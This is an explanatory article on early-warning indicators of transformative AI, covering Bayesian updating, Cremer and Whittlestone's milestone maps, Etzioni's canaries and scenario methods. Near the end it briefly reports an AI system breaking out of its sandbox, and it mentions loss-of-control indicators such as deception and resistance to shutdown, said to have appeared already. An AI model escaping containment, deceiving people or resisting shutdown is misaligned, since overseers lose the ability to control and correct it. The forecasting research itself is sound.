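# Early-warning indicators of progress toward transformative AI

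## What an early-warning indicator is and how it changes a forecast

An early-warning indicator of transformative AI is an observation that a forecaster picks in advance because it is more likely if transformative AI is near than if it is not. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are very large, broad and hard to reverse; writers often compare these effects with those of the industrial revolution. An indicator can be a test score, a sum of money or a change in hiring. Forecasters use indicators because there are no past cases of transformative AI to count, so the evidence has to come from developments that precede it.

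The practice is older than the interest in AI. Intelligence analysts keep lists of events that tend to come before a military attack. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles first written for CIA staff, Heuer (1999) pointed out that many of the troop movements on such a list also fit a bluff, in which a government wants diplomatic leverage and never attacks. An analyst who considers only the attack will take every movement as confirmation. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) set out a method for finding early signs in AI, because they thought people struggle to foresee a technology's effects before its release and may be too late to shape them afterwards.

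### What counts as transformative

The usual definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In its short form, transformative AI is AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky thought this left a great deal to judgement and added a longer version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

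- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, unaided and at roughly human cost.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky called even this version far from precise. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds so similar to talk of a "4th industrial revolution."

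Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions then in circulation, Karnofsky's among them, and found all four somewhat ambiguous. Their own starting point is what they call practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has. Such change can be more or less broad and more or less extreme, which gives three levels:

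- **Narrowly transformative AI** could change one domain irreversibly, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- **Transformative AI** could do so across most important aspects of life, as electricity did. A general rise in economic productivity would be one key indicator of it.
- **Radically transformative AI** could also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done.

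Karnofsky's short definition matches only Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radical level. It also requires the change to happen, whereas they define each level by the *potential* for change. A powerful system that sat unused in a laboratory might therefore count for them but not for Karnofsky.

How to read a sign depends on which outcome a forecaster is interested in. A general rise in productivity comes too late to warn of the middle level, because it is close to being the outcome itself. Someone waiting for the radical level might treat the same rise as an early sign, and someone worried about warfare could ignore it.

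A strict definition of transformative AI can also change whether an indicator counts as a success. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, counted only AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They split the path to it into steps in software, hardware and politics, gave each step a probability between 16% and 95% assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied these to get 0.4%. Superhuman but expensive AI would not meet their definition, though it might well satisfy Karnofsky's clause about scientists. If such a system appeared in 2040, an indicator that had preceded it could be counted as a success under Karnofsky's definition but an error under theirs.

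In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three events that forecasters often treat as one. First, an AI system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, widely used products include that ability. Later still, the ability measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

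Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. The median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain that the later outcome requires economic deployment as well as ability. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, found a similar gap in an earlier survey (2061 against 2138), but thought the respondents probably weren't thinking very hard, since machines that can do every task ought soon to be able to do every job. A forecaster can't answer whether a sign "points to transformative AI" until the outcome has a definition and a date.

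### Input measures and symptoms

Input measures track what goes into AI progress, mainly investment and compute (the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems). Symptoms are effects of that progress, such as a new ability, a fall in hiring, or a higher score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems).

Karnofsky explains the appeal of input measures with a pan of water. At 150°F it shows no bubbles, but someone who knows that it was at 70°F earlier and that water boils at 212°F can tell that it will boil. Similarly, in January 2020 there was little sense of a global emergency over COVID-19, but people who looked at the growth in cases could foresee one. Water has a known boiling point, whereas an AI forecaster has to estimate how much compute would be enough and whether compute is what matters most. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment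 as highly robust signals, but the rating covers only how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict a date. They also describe compute as necessary but not sufficient for new abilities.

Forecasters can use a symptom without knowing the threshold at which the outcome occurs, at least when the symptom is close to the outcome. But a symptom can be a leading sign, which appears before the outcome, or a lagging sign, which appears after it and so comes too late to give warning. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity, so productivity would have been a poor way to learn that electric power had arrived. Sarma and colleagues caution against assuming the same delay for AI, because it spreads through software that people already have. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

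The share of AI research done by AI systems belongs to both groups. A growing share would be a symptom of what current systems can do and also an input to the next ones. Sarma and colleagues consider it the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and lead time

Once the outcome has a definition and a period, a sign can turn out in four ways.

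| | Transformative AI arrives in the period | It does not arrive in the period |
|---|---|---|
| **The sign appears beforehand** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The sign does not appear beforehand** | Miss | Correct all-clear |

False alarms are easy to find in the history of technology. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that they do not seem to have led to more broadly transformative technologies. Anyone who expected in 1945 that they would lead to a transformed economy would have been wrong. Chess is a smaller example. Computers were beating the best human players by 1997, long before they could reliably tell cats from dogs in photographs, so superhuman chess was a bad guide to how soon other abilities would follow.

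Misses are harder to study in advance because a miss is the absence of a warning sign. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone take seriously the possibility that a sudden advance could bring radical change without any of the smaller changes people were waiting for. They think too little work has been done on when lesser transformations come before greater ones.

Lead time is the time between the sign and the outcome. A correct warning that comes a week ahead is of little use to a government that needs two years to pass a law. Lead time trades off against accuracy. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI systems automate more than 50% of AI research. A threshold of 20% would probably give earlier notice but more false alarms. A threshold of 90% would make a false alarm less likely, but it might leave hardly any time to act on the warning,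 and if AI advanced fast enough, the outcome could arrive first.

### How much a sign should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before looking for the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the sign if the outcome is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the outcome is not coming.

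Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and chooses a sign to look for over the next four. The forecaster thinks the sign has a 60% chance of appearing in those four years if transformative AI is coming within the ten, and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. If the sign appears, the odds triple from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

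If the four years pass without the sign, the forecaster needs the probabilities of *not* seeing it, which are 0.4 and 0.8. Their ratio of 0.5 halves the odds from 1:9 to 1:18, so the forecast drops to 1 in 19, or about 5%.

Imagine 1,000 situations like this one. In 100 of them transformative AI is on its way, and the sign appears in 60. In the other 900 it is not on its way, and the sign appears in 180. False alarms therefore outnumber hits by three to one, even though the sign is three times as likely when transformative AI is coming, because there are nine times as many situations in which it is not. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Bayes' rule* makes the same point about cancer tests, where even fairly strong evidence of a rare disease may not make the disease probable.

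People who learn the same thing from a sign can therefore still disagree widely about what to expect, because they started from different probabilities. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted the same two probabilities for their own outcome, seeing the sign would raise their forecast from 0.4% to about 1.2%. Someone who began at 50% would go to 75%.

The rule also helps forecasters check their reasoning. In the example, the forecaster has a 24% chance of seeing the sign and raising the forecast to 25%, and a 76% chance of not seeing it and lowering the forecast to about 5%. Weighted by these chances, the two forecasts average to the original 10%. A forecaster who plans to raise the forecast if a sign appears, but leave it unchanged if it doesn't, has therefore made a mistake.

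DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby, in an explanation on the forum LessWrong, note that a forecaster can update without knowing the two probabilities, so long as the ratio between them is known. That is true for a sign that has appeared. Its absence is another matter, as three signs with a prior of 10% show:

| Probability if the outcome is coming | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Forecast if the sign appears | Forecast if it does not |
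|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 25% | 5% |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 10% | 5% |

Seeing the sign in the middle row is strong evidence, but the sign is rare and hardly anyone expected it, so its absence barely changes the forecast. The sign in the bottom row is one that nearly everybody expects in any case, such as another year of growth in AI investment. Seeing it should change the forecast very little, but not seeing it should halve the odds. Heuer compares evidence that fits every explanation to a patient's high temperature, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

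The 0.6 and the 0.2 are judgements, and they are the forecast's weak point. A hospital can estimate how often a test is wrong by following thousands of patients, but transformative AI would arrive only once, so forecasters have no past arrivals from which to estimate how often a sign precedes it. Writing the probabilities down doesn't make them accurate, but it lets another forecaster see which one to dispute.

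### Why absence needs a date

The fall to 5% depended on the four-year limit, because 0.4 and 0.8 are the probabilities that the sign will not have appeared by then. Without a limit, those probabilities cannot be assigned. If a forecaster says only that AI will "at some point" run a company unaided, no number of years without it happening will count against the forecast.

Heuer discusses a well-established proposition in political theory that economic development and an influx of foreign ideas make feudal societies unstable. This implied that the Saudi monarchy would not last. But the proposition gave no time frame, so the monarchy's survival from one year to the next could not refute it. Heuer proposed developing the theory in more detail until it yielded early-warning indicators that analysts could look for.

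If an indicator has a deadline, its absence is informative even before the deadline passes. Suppose the sign in the example is equally likely to appear at any time in the four years. The probability of not seeing it in the first two years is then 0.7 if the forecast event will happen and 0.9 if it won't, so after two years without the sign, the forecast should fall from 10% to about 8%.

### The three tasks

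Forecasting with early-warning indicators requires choosing signs, linking them to an outcome, and monitoring them. To use Sarma and colleagues' 50% threshold for automated AI research, for example, a forecaster has to choose it over other possible signs, explain why long timelines would become less plausible once AI passed it, and measure the share of research that is automated. Outsiders can measure that share only from indirect clues, because the laboratories hold the data.

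More indicators do not always improve a forecast. Heuer describes an experiment in which eight experienced racing handicappers predicted the results of 40 past races, using first 5, then 10, 20 and 40 pieces of information about each horse. Their average accuracy stayed the same, but their confidence rose steadily. A long list of AI indicators could have the same effect, especially if several of them measure the same thing, which is quite possible.

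A forecast can change because an indicator's reading changes or because a forecaster changes their view of what the reading implies. Both happened in 2026, when the forecasting group AI Futures revised its estimates, partly because time horizons measured by the evaluator METR were growing faster than before. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. One of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, also lowered his estimate of the time horizon AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one at an 80% success rate, because a new model had impressed him. Both changes are legitimate, but only the faster growth is a change in the indicator.

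People who take early warning seriously disagree about how to do these tasks and whether they are worth doing. Cremer and Whittlestone would map which milestones (specific capabilities or events on the way to transformative AI) make others possible, and watch the ones that most of the rest depend on. Scenario forecasters start with detailed pictures of the future and work back to questions whose answers would show early on which picture is coming true. Extrapolators such as Karnofsky prefer to project measurable trends, above all in compute and, for some of them, in benchmark scores, and to estimate when those trends will reach a level that matters. Sceptics expect that no sign will bring a timely response. They can cite Sarma and colleagues' observation that AI has passed one remarkable threshold after another without any single one changing policy dramatically.

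## The case for mapping which milestones unlock others

Cremer and Whittlestone call a milestone a canary if it makes many later ones possible or must be reached before an important one. The name comes from the birds that gave coal miners early warning of bad air. The two researchers first described their method for identifying canaries in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, presented at a workshop in 2020, and developed it in a 2021 paper.

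### What surveys and trackers leave out

Surveys of experts mostly produce dates. Cremer and Whittlestone distrust these dates because the questions are often ambiguous and the people answering have had no training in forecasting. They also object that surveys leave out the reasoning behind the dates, which would be a problem even if the dates were accurate. If one researcher expects human-level AI in ten years and another in eighty, the survey records the gap but not what the second researcher thinks is missing or what result would change either person's mind, so it gives a government little to act on.

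Projects that track AI progress have the opposite weakness. They follow many indicators in the present but have no systematic way to decide which matter most for transformative AI. Limited attention forces a choice among them, and Cremer and Whittlestone would prefer that choice to rest on reasons that other people can inspect.

The case for mapping milestones depends on abilities arriving in some order, with a few of them making many others possible. In human evolution, for example, a musical protolanguage may have made grammar possible. In AI, researchers learned to train neural networks with many layers by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network slightly after each small batch of examples. This arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Someone who knew that all three fields relied on this technique could have expected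 the second and third advances after seeing the first, instead of being surprised by each, and would have known not to count them as three independent signs.

### How the method works

Forecasters first pick the event they want warning of and ask experts what stands in its way. Cremer and Whittlestone would ask machine-learning researchers what goes wrong with the methods they use every day, rather than what route leads to human-level AI, because the researchers have no special knowledge of that route. They would ask psychologists which human abilities machines seem to lack. Each shortcoming the experts name then becomes a milestone. If an expert says that AI needs far too many examples, for instance, the milestone is learning from a few. The group should include specialists in animal cognition and child development, who know the order in which abilities appear in animals and children.

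Next, the experts draw a directed causal graph, in which each milestone is a node and arrows connect the nodes. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. Experts can give it a stronger meaning, such as that B is impossible without A. They may draw graphs individually and merge them in discussion, or draw one together and vote where they can't agree. One version, suggested in the 2020 paper, is a fuzzy cognitive map, in which each node has a value between 0 and 1 for AI's progress on that milestone. Each arrow can also have a weight, so that a computer can simulate how progress on one node affects the rest.

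Finally, the experts look for canaries in the graph. A node with many outgoing arrows is a candidate, because progress there should help with many other things. Cremer and Whittlestone let the experts decide how many arrows are enough. A bottleneck is also a candidate, because AI has to pass through it to reach something important.

### An example with six nodes

Suppose the event is an AI that can hold an office job for a year without help. Most of the graph below follows Cremer and Whittlestone's account of flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it and use it in new tasks. The arrows leading to the AI office worker are invented.

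| Node | Where its arrows lead |
|---|---|
| Compact representations | Flexible memory |
| Flexible memory | Revising old conclusions; continual learning; planning with delayed rewards |
| Revising old conclusions | AI office worker |
| Continual learning | AI office worker |
| Planning with delayed rewards | AI office worker |
| AI office worker | None (this is the event) |

An AI cannot store everything it perceives in full, so it needs compact representations before it can have a flexible memory. With such a memory, it can revisit an old conclusion when new information comes in, add to its knowledge as it works, and recall which of its past actions eventually led to good results.

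Flexible memory has three outgoing arrows, more than any other node, so it is a canary. Compact representations have only one, so the 2020 paper's method, which only counts arrows, would miss them. But every path to the office worker node starts with compact representations, so they are a bottleneck and, under the 2021 version of the method, also a canary.

Bottlenecks are most informative when they fail to appear. Suppose a forecaster gives the AI office worker a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and is fairly sure that it needs compact representations. The forecaster gives these a 95% chance of appearing in the next four years if the office worker will arrive within ten, and a 50% chance otherwise. Seeing them in that time would raise the forecast from 10% to about 17%, while not seeing them would lower it to about 1%. A correct map of which milestones unlock others gives the forecaster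 reasons for probabilities that would otherwise be guesses.

A wrong map could badly mislead the same forecaster. Suppose engineers connect the AI to a searchable diary, and by reading its own notes it learns on the job, revises its conclusions and plans ahead. This opens a second route to the office worker, so flexible memory is no longer a bottleneck, and anyone still waiting for it would get no warning. This assumes that the diary doesn't itself count as flexible memory, which the definition leaves unclear.

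### The trial on high-level machine intelligence

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs like an average human adult on the cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. A footnote in the 2020 paper uses a much stricter definition, the ability to do every task better than human workers. They used interviews with 25 experts about what was holding back deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Fourteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and the others included philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and a specialist in animal cognition. The interviewer asked what deep learning would never be able to do, and whether it had limitations that other people seemed not to notice.

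Cremer and Whittlestone drew 34 milestones from the experts' answers. They kept each expert's own terms, and they warn that several milestones may be the same problem under different names. Some milestones are fairly concrete, such as answering open-ended questions about an image, but others, such as conscious perception, have no accepted test.

They then drew the graph themselves, without the group of experts that the method calls for, and they describe the result as preliminary and as one of many possible maps. In the 2021 paper it yields three canaries:

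- Representations that allow variable binding and disentanglement. Variable binding means attaching a value to a symbol, as in x = 2, so that the symbol can stand for the value elsewhere. A disentangled representation keeps separate things separate, such as an object's colour and its shape. Cremer and Whittlestone expected this ability to underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
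- Flexible memory, which they expected to lead to continual learning, learning from changing data and the revision of old interpretations.
- Positing unobservables, which means using concepts for things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. They thought this important for reasoning about causes.

In 2020 the same two people, working from the same interviews, had found only the first two. Other experts could easily have come up with a different list.

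### The voter-manipulation illustration

In their 2021 paper, Cremer and Whittlestone also sketch how the method would work for a narrower event, the use of AI to manipulate voters. Interviewers would talk to people who run online political campaigns or operate fake accounts for governments, since they know what limits their influence. These people might say that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Cremer and Whittlestone assume, for illustration, that this is the main bottleneck. Machine-learning researchers, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists would then map the language skills a more convincing bot would need. One of these, perhaps sentiment analysis (detecting the feeling expressed in a text), might turn out to be a canary, and regulators could monitor research on it or restrict access to it.

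Cremer and Whittlestone did not conduct these interviews, but the method looks better suited to this question than to high-level machine intelligence. The interviewees would be describing an obstacle they meet at work, and researchers could measure how long people keep talking to bots and how much a campaign costs. Within two years of the paper, anyone could use a chatbot that conversed fluently, so researchers could now check whether the assumed bottleneck was real.

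The illustration also shows why Cremer and Whittlestone care about public participation as well as accuracy. A small number of powerful people make most of the decisions about AI. A specific sign would give citizens something concrete to discuss while they could still influence what happened. Cremer and Whittlestone mention Taiwan, which has run successful open consultations on complicated questions of technology policy.

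### Etzioni's list of canaries

Cremer and Whittlestone took the word "canary" from a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review* by Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni proposed four signs that superintelligence was close, without interviewing experts or mapping which milestones unlock others. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a post on LessWrong, reprints the article with a critic's comments.

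| Canary | What would count |
|---|---|
| Setting its own learning problems | An AI identifies something to learn and frames the problem itself, work that people did in 2020 |
| Self-driving cars | Driving at human level; a limited roll-out is not enough |
| AI doctors | Approximating a human doctor across a wide range of tasks and unexpected circumstances; reading medical images is not enough |
| Dialogue | A substantive conversation on a rich topic with an assistant such as Alexa |

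Etzioni left out the Turing test, in which a person converses with a computer and a human and tries to tell them apart, because he thought AI that could pass it would already be at human level. He also left out victories at games such as Go, because people had done most of the work of turning the game into a problem a computer could solve. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), an interview with the philosopher John Etchemendy, Etzioni said the first canary was probably the most interesting. He said people still defined the problem and chose how to represent it, leaving the machine only the "last mile" of finding patterns in the data.

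The critic on LessWrong mostly accepted the four signs but rejected what Etzioni inferred from them. Etzioni thought that fears of superintelligence were a distraction until one of the signs appeared, and that there would then be ample time to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The critic answered that signs so close to human-level AI would leave little time, while the preparation might take many years. By Etzioni's reasoning, a government could refuse to fund pandemic preparation until a local outbreak had begun.

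The critic also complained that Etzioni was guessing at the order in which abilities would arrive, with no more data than the people he accused of speculating. A map would still contain guesses, but readers could see them. The article doesn't explain why AI would have to drive well before it could reach human level at other work. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) called driving a good canary because it poses a complex set of problems and because so many people were trying to solve them. But all that effort could just as well make driving a worse canary, because with enough money, engineers may solve it by methods that are of little use for anything else, much as they did with chess.

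### Whether AI has reached Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries

The best evidence concerns variable binding. Some cognitive scientists had long argued that neural networks would struggle with it without built-in machinery. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, without adding such machinery. They gave it short programs of 16 assignments, such as k = 2 and j = k, and asked for the value of one variable. To answer, the network had to follow a chain of up to four assignments and ignore others that led elsewhere.

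The network learned in three phases. At first it had learned only to answer with a number, and it was right about 12% of the time. Then its accuracy jumped to 56%, because it had learned to pick the number on the first or second line, where long chains often begin. Finally its accuracy exceeded 99.9%. To find out how it did this, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and copied parts of the network's resulting internal activity into its run on the original program. Copying the right parts switched the answer to the new number, which let them trace the value as it passed from one variable to the next. A network can therefore acquire variable binding through training alone. But anyone who scores canaries only by a network's outputs might mistake the 56% accuracy of the middle phase for half-learned binding, when the network was mostly guessing from a number's position.

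Disentanglement is harder to establish. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One evolved through open-ended search in an experiment called Picbreeder, and the other was trained in the ordinary way, by stochastic gradient descent. The evolved network came close to having one component for each feature of the image, whereas the trained network had split single concepts into several pieces and mixed them up with others. In an image generator with this fault, changing someone's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the fault too, but their direct evidence comes from tiny networks that can each draw only one image.

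Even so, the skulls show that good performance cannot prove that an AI has disentangled representations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations can match on all observed data and still differ when someone intervenes. Wu and colleagues could intervene because their network was small and they knew the right answer to every program. According to Kumar and colleagues, large language models have too many possible inputs for anyone to inspect their behaviour in full. Researchers are still looking for better ways to produce disentangled representations. In *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, Velasquez Olivera (2026) proposed representing each factor as a vector and adding the vectors together, which made the representation more robust to noise.

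Two of the abilities that Cremer and Whittlestone placed after this canary have arrived, since AI now writes grammatical text and proves new theorems. By October 2020, Etchemendy had already described the output of OpenAI's GPT-3 as remarkably coherent, with occasional grammatical mistakes. The studies of binding inside transformers that Wu and colleagues cite date from 2023 and 2024. Language models may have learned variable binding first, as the map predicts, or they may not have needed it for grammar. Either way, people could see AI writing grammatical text years before they had good evidence of variable binding, so the canary gave them no warning.

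The evidence on flexible memory is mixed. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues called continual learning one of the field's next frontiers, so at least one ability that was expected to follow from flexible memory had not fully arrived. They also suspect that entangled representations make continual learning harder, which resembles the path on Cremer and Whittlestone's map from the first canary through flexible memory to continual learning. But the growth in METR's time horizons suggests that AI has improved at long tasks, which often involve delayed feedback, and Cremer and Whittlestone expected handling delayed feedback to require flexible memory too. AI agents can save notes to a file and search them later, so whether flexible memory came before the improvement on long tasks depends on whether such notes count as flexible memory.

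Positing unobservables may be the hardest of the three to score. Cremer and Whittlestone define it in terms of things a visual scene doesn't show, but language models learn from text, where writers name numbers and intentions outright. A model that explains why a character lied might have worked out the character's intention, or it might have learned the usual form of such explanations. The definition includes no test to distinguish these cases.

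Wu and colleagues have demonstrated one part of one canary, in a small network, and we can't tell whether the rest has been achieved without sharper definitions. This counts against the list more than the method, because two people drew the graph and the milestones were experts' informal descriptions. Cremer and Whittlestone had proposed building benchmarks for the canaries, and they expected narrower questions to give more certain answers. Milestones from later interviews are easier to check. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for example, one researcher proposed watching for AI that makes AI researchers ten times more productive. But that milestone is much closer to the outcome, so it would leave less time to respond.

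### Whether Etzioni's canaries have fallen

In October 2020 Etzioni said that none had fallen. OpenAI released ChatGPT two years later, and by any ordinary reading it could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. At the end of 2023 Etzioni told GeekWire that the past year had been a wake-up call and he didn't think anyone in the field had anticipated how quickly it would come. He had also suggested the SAT, the American college admissions test, including its essays, as a first hurdle in any serious Turing test. Language models have since done well on exams of that kind.

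The other three are open to argument. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but Etzioni had said in advance that limited deployment would not count, and he gave no test for human-level driving. He also did not say how well an AI doctor would have to perform, or in how many kinds of case. For the first canary, he told Etchemendy that the program would label its own data and formulate its own loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. But his description begins with the program deciding for itself that it wants to learn something. An AI that labeled the data and formulated the loss function at a researcher's request would have done most of the technical work without making that decision.

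Forecasters disagree about how much warning the dialogue canary gave. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports two forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Ege Erdil at around 20%. If it happens by then, the canary will have given at most about six years' warning, four of which have already passed. If full automation arrives in 2040, Erdil's median date, the canary will have preceded it by about 17 years.

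Etzioni had hoped that canaries would ground a speculative argument in evidence, but that has happened only in part. In *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) describes debating MIT professor Max Tegmark about an incident that summer in which an OpenAI system broke out of its sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. They disagreed about whether the incident was a case of rogue AI or human error, but agreed that self-regulation by companies won't work.

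### Objections and replies

The arrows are the least certain part of any such map. The 2020 paper cites an earlier survey in which experts found many different relationships between AI milestones plausible. Cremer and Whittlestone reply that researchers already rely on such maps, because choosing one project over another means betting on which advances will lead to others. They argue that if experts write down their assumptions, others can dispute them, and that a varied group should correct some of its members' mistakes. They also propose marking the doubtful arrows and redrawing the graph as results come in. This is a good argument for drawing maps, but acting on them is riskier. A majority vote will produce a tidy graph even if the experts disagree about most of it, and a regulator who sees only the graph may think the matter more settled than it is.

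A map that looks correct can also fail if there is a second route to a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone treat a node as a bottleneck only if no other path leads around it, but experts can rule out only the paths they have thought of. Developers got grammatical text largely by training bigger networks on more text, without first setting out to build the symbol-like representations that the map put before grammar. Forecasters can partly guard against this by watching the later milestones as well as the canaries. If continual learning appeared without anything resembling flexible memory, they would know that an arrow was wrong.

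Lead time is a more awkward problem. Cremer and Whittlestone concede that one canary could unlock later milestones too quickly for anyone to act on the warning. They are particularly interested in canaries for rapid or discontinuous progress, which may give the least notice. They suggest that future maps include estimates of how long each step will take. This would bring back the kind of date estimates they criticised in surveys, though for smaller steps and with reasons given.

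Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low threshold for calling something a canary, because they would rather put slightly too much effort into monitoring canaries that turn out not to matter than miss an important change. That seems right if a false alarm takes up only some researchers' time, but less clearly right if it leads to a restrictive law or if people stop listening after several false alarms. They accept that a wrong map could draw attention away from more important problems, but they still prefer mapping to the likely alternative, in which each scholar guesses alone.

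The last objection is that developers could use a list of bottlenecks to choose what to work on next. Cremer and Whittlestone admit that their method might speed up AI progress, and they ask people to use it with caution. They could keep the maps private, but public debate is a large part of the purpose. The danger from the 2021 map was probably small, since the experts described problems that people in the field already knew about. A more accurate map would give forecasters better warning, but it would also help developers decide which problems to solve first.

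## The case for working back from imagined futures

Scenario forecasters write out several ways the next few years could go, in enough detail that the scenarios differ on something people could observe fairly soon, and then look for it. People who map milestones instead start with abilities and ask what each would make possible.

*Issue Decomposition*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's guide to writing forecasting questions, explains that scenarios help people think through a complicated problem, but nobody can prepare for every scenario. Probability forecasts help people choose among them, but become less accurate the further ahead they go. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock therefore proposed combining the two by writing clusters of short-range questions whose answers would show early on which imagined future was emerging.

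### Indications and warning

Intelligence analysts have long used a similar method called "indications and warning." They describe the scenario they fear, list what they would see if it were under way, regularly rate each item, and revise the list as they learn more.

Suppose analysts fear that a country will invade its neighbour in the spring. They write down two scenarios, an invasion and a military exercise, and look for signs that fit only one. Tanks near the border would fit both. Fresh blood at field hospitals would be stronger evidence of an invasion, because blood keeps for only a few weeks and an exercise needs little of it. But a government that knew what the analysts were watching could send the blood as part of a bluff.

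The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the method to AI, working back from a state in which operators can no longer stop or reverse what an AI system does. This outcome is different from transformative AI. The institute defines an indicator as a behaviour that would in theory signal this outcome, and an indication as documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. It proposes seven indicators, including deception and resistance to shutdown, and a scale of warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a breakdown of control). At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research. Levels 2 to 4 cover increasingly frequent and serious incidents in products that people use.

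According to the Institute for Security and Technology, all seven behaviours have already appeared, in experiments and in deployed products. A yes-or-no checklist would therefore show nothing new, but the scale can still track how common the behaviours become. To make a forecast from a level on the scale, someone would also have to judge how often such incidents would happen if control were not in danger.

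### What a question is worth

Forecasters with many possible signs to watch and little time need to compare them before knowing which will appear. One measure is the expected squared change in the forecast. The forecaster squares the change that each possible finding about a sign would cause, multiplies each square by the chance of that finding, and adds the results.

Take the earlier sign with probabilities of 60% and 20%. From a starting forecast of 10%, there is a 24% chance that the forecast will rise by 15 percentage points and a 76% chance that it will fall by about 4.7 points:

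0.24 × 0.15² + 0.76 × 0.047² ≈ 0.0071

The most any sign could do is remove all of the forecast's expected squared error. At a 10% forecast, that error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is the variance of an outcome counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The sign in the example removes 0.0071 of this, or about 8%.

A much rarer sign can be worth more:

| Probability if the outcome is coming | Probability if it is not | Chance of seeing the sign | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it does not | Variance removed |
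|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 24% | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 4% | 77% | 7% | 20% |

Only one in four of the common sign's warnings is correct. Over 1,000 situations, the rare sign gives 39 warnings, and 30 of them are correct. But it misses 70 of the 100 cases in which transformative AI is on its way, while the common sign misses 40. A government that mainly wants to avoid surprise might reasonably prefer the common sign, even though the rare one has the higher value.

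The rare sign's advantage also depends heavily on the 0.01 estimate. If the true figure were 0.05, the sign would remove only about 8% of the variance, the same as the common sign. Few people can tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance when judging an event that has never happened.

### Conditional trees

The most careful attempt to find valuable questions about AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build small diagrams of events that would change their minds. Each branch shows how much more or less likely the final outcome becomes if an event happens. These links need not be causal, unlike Cremer and Whittlestone's arrows, so an event can belong in the tree just because it would be good evidence.

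The outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range predictions. In an hour-long interview, each person first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events, often by 2030, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly raise that probability. The interviewee chose the best one, gave a new probability assuming it had happened, and repeated the exercise for two later dates. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

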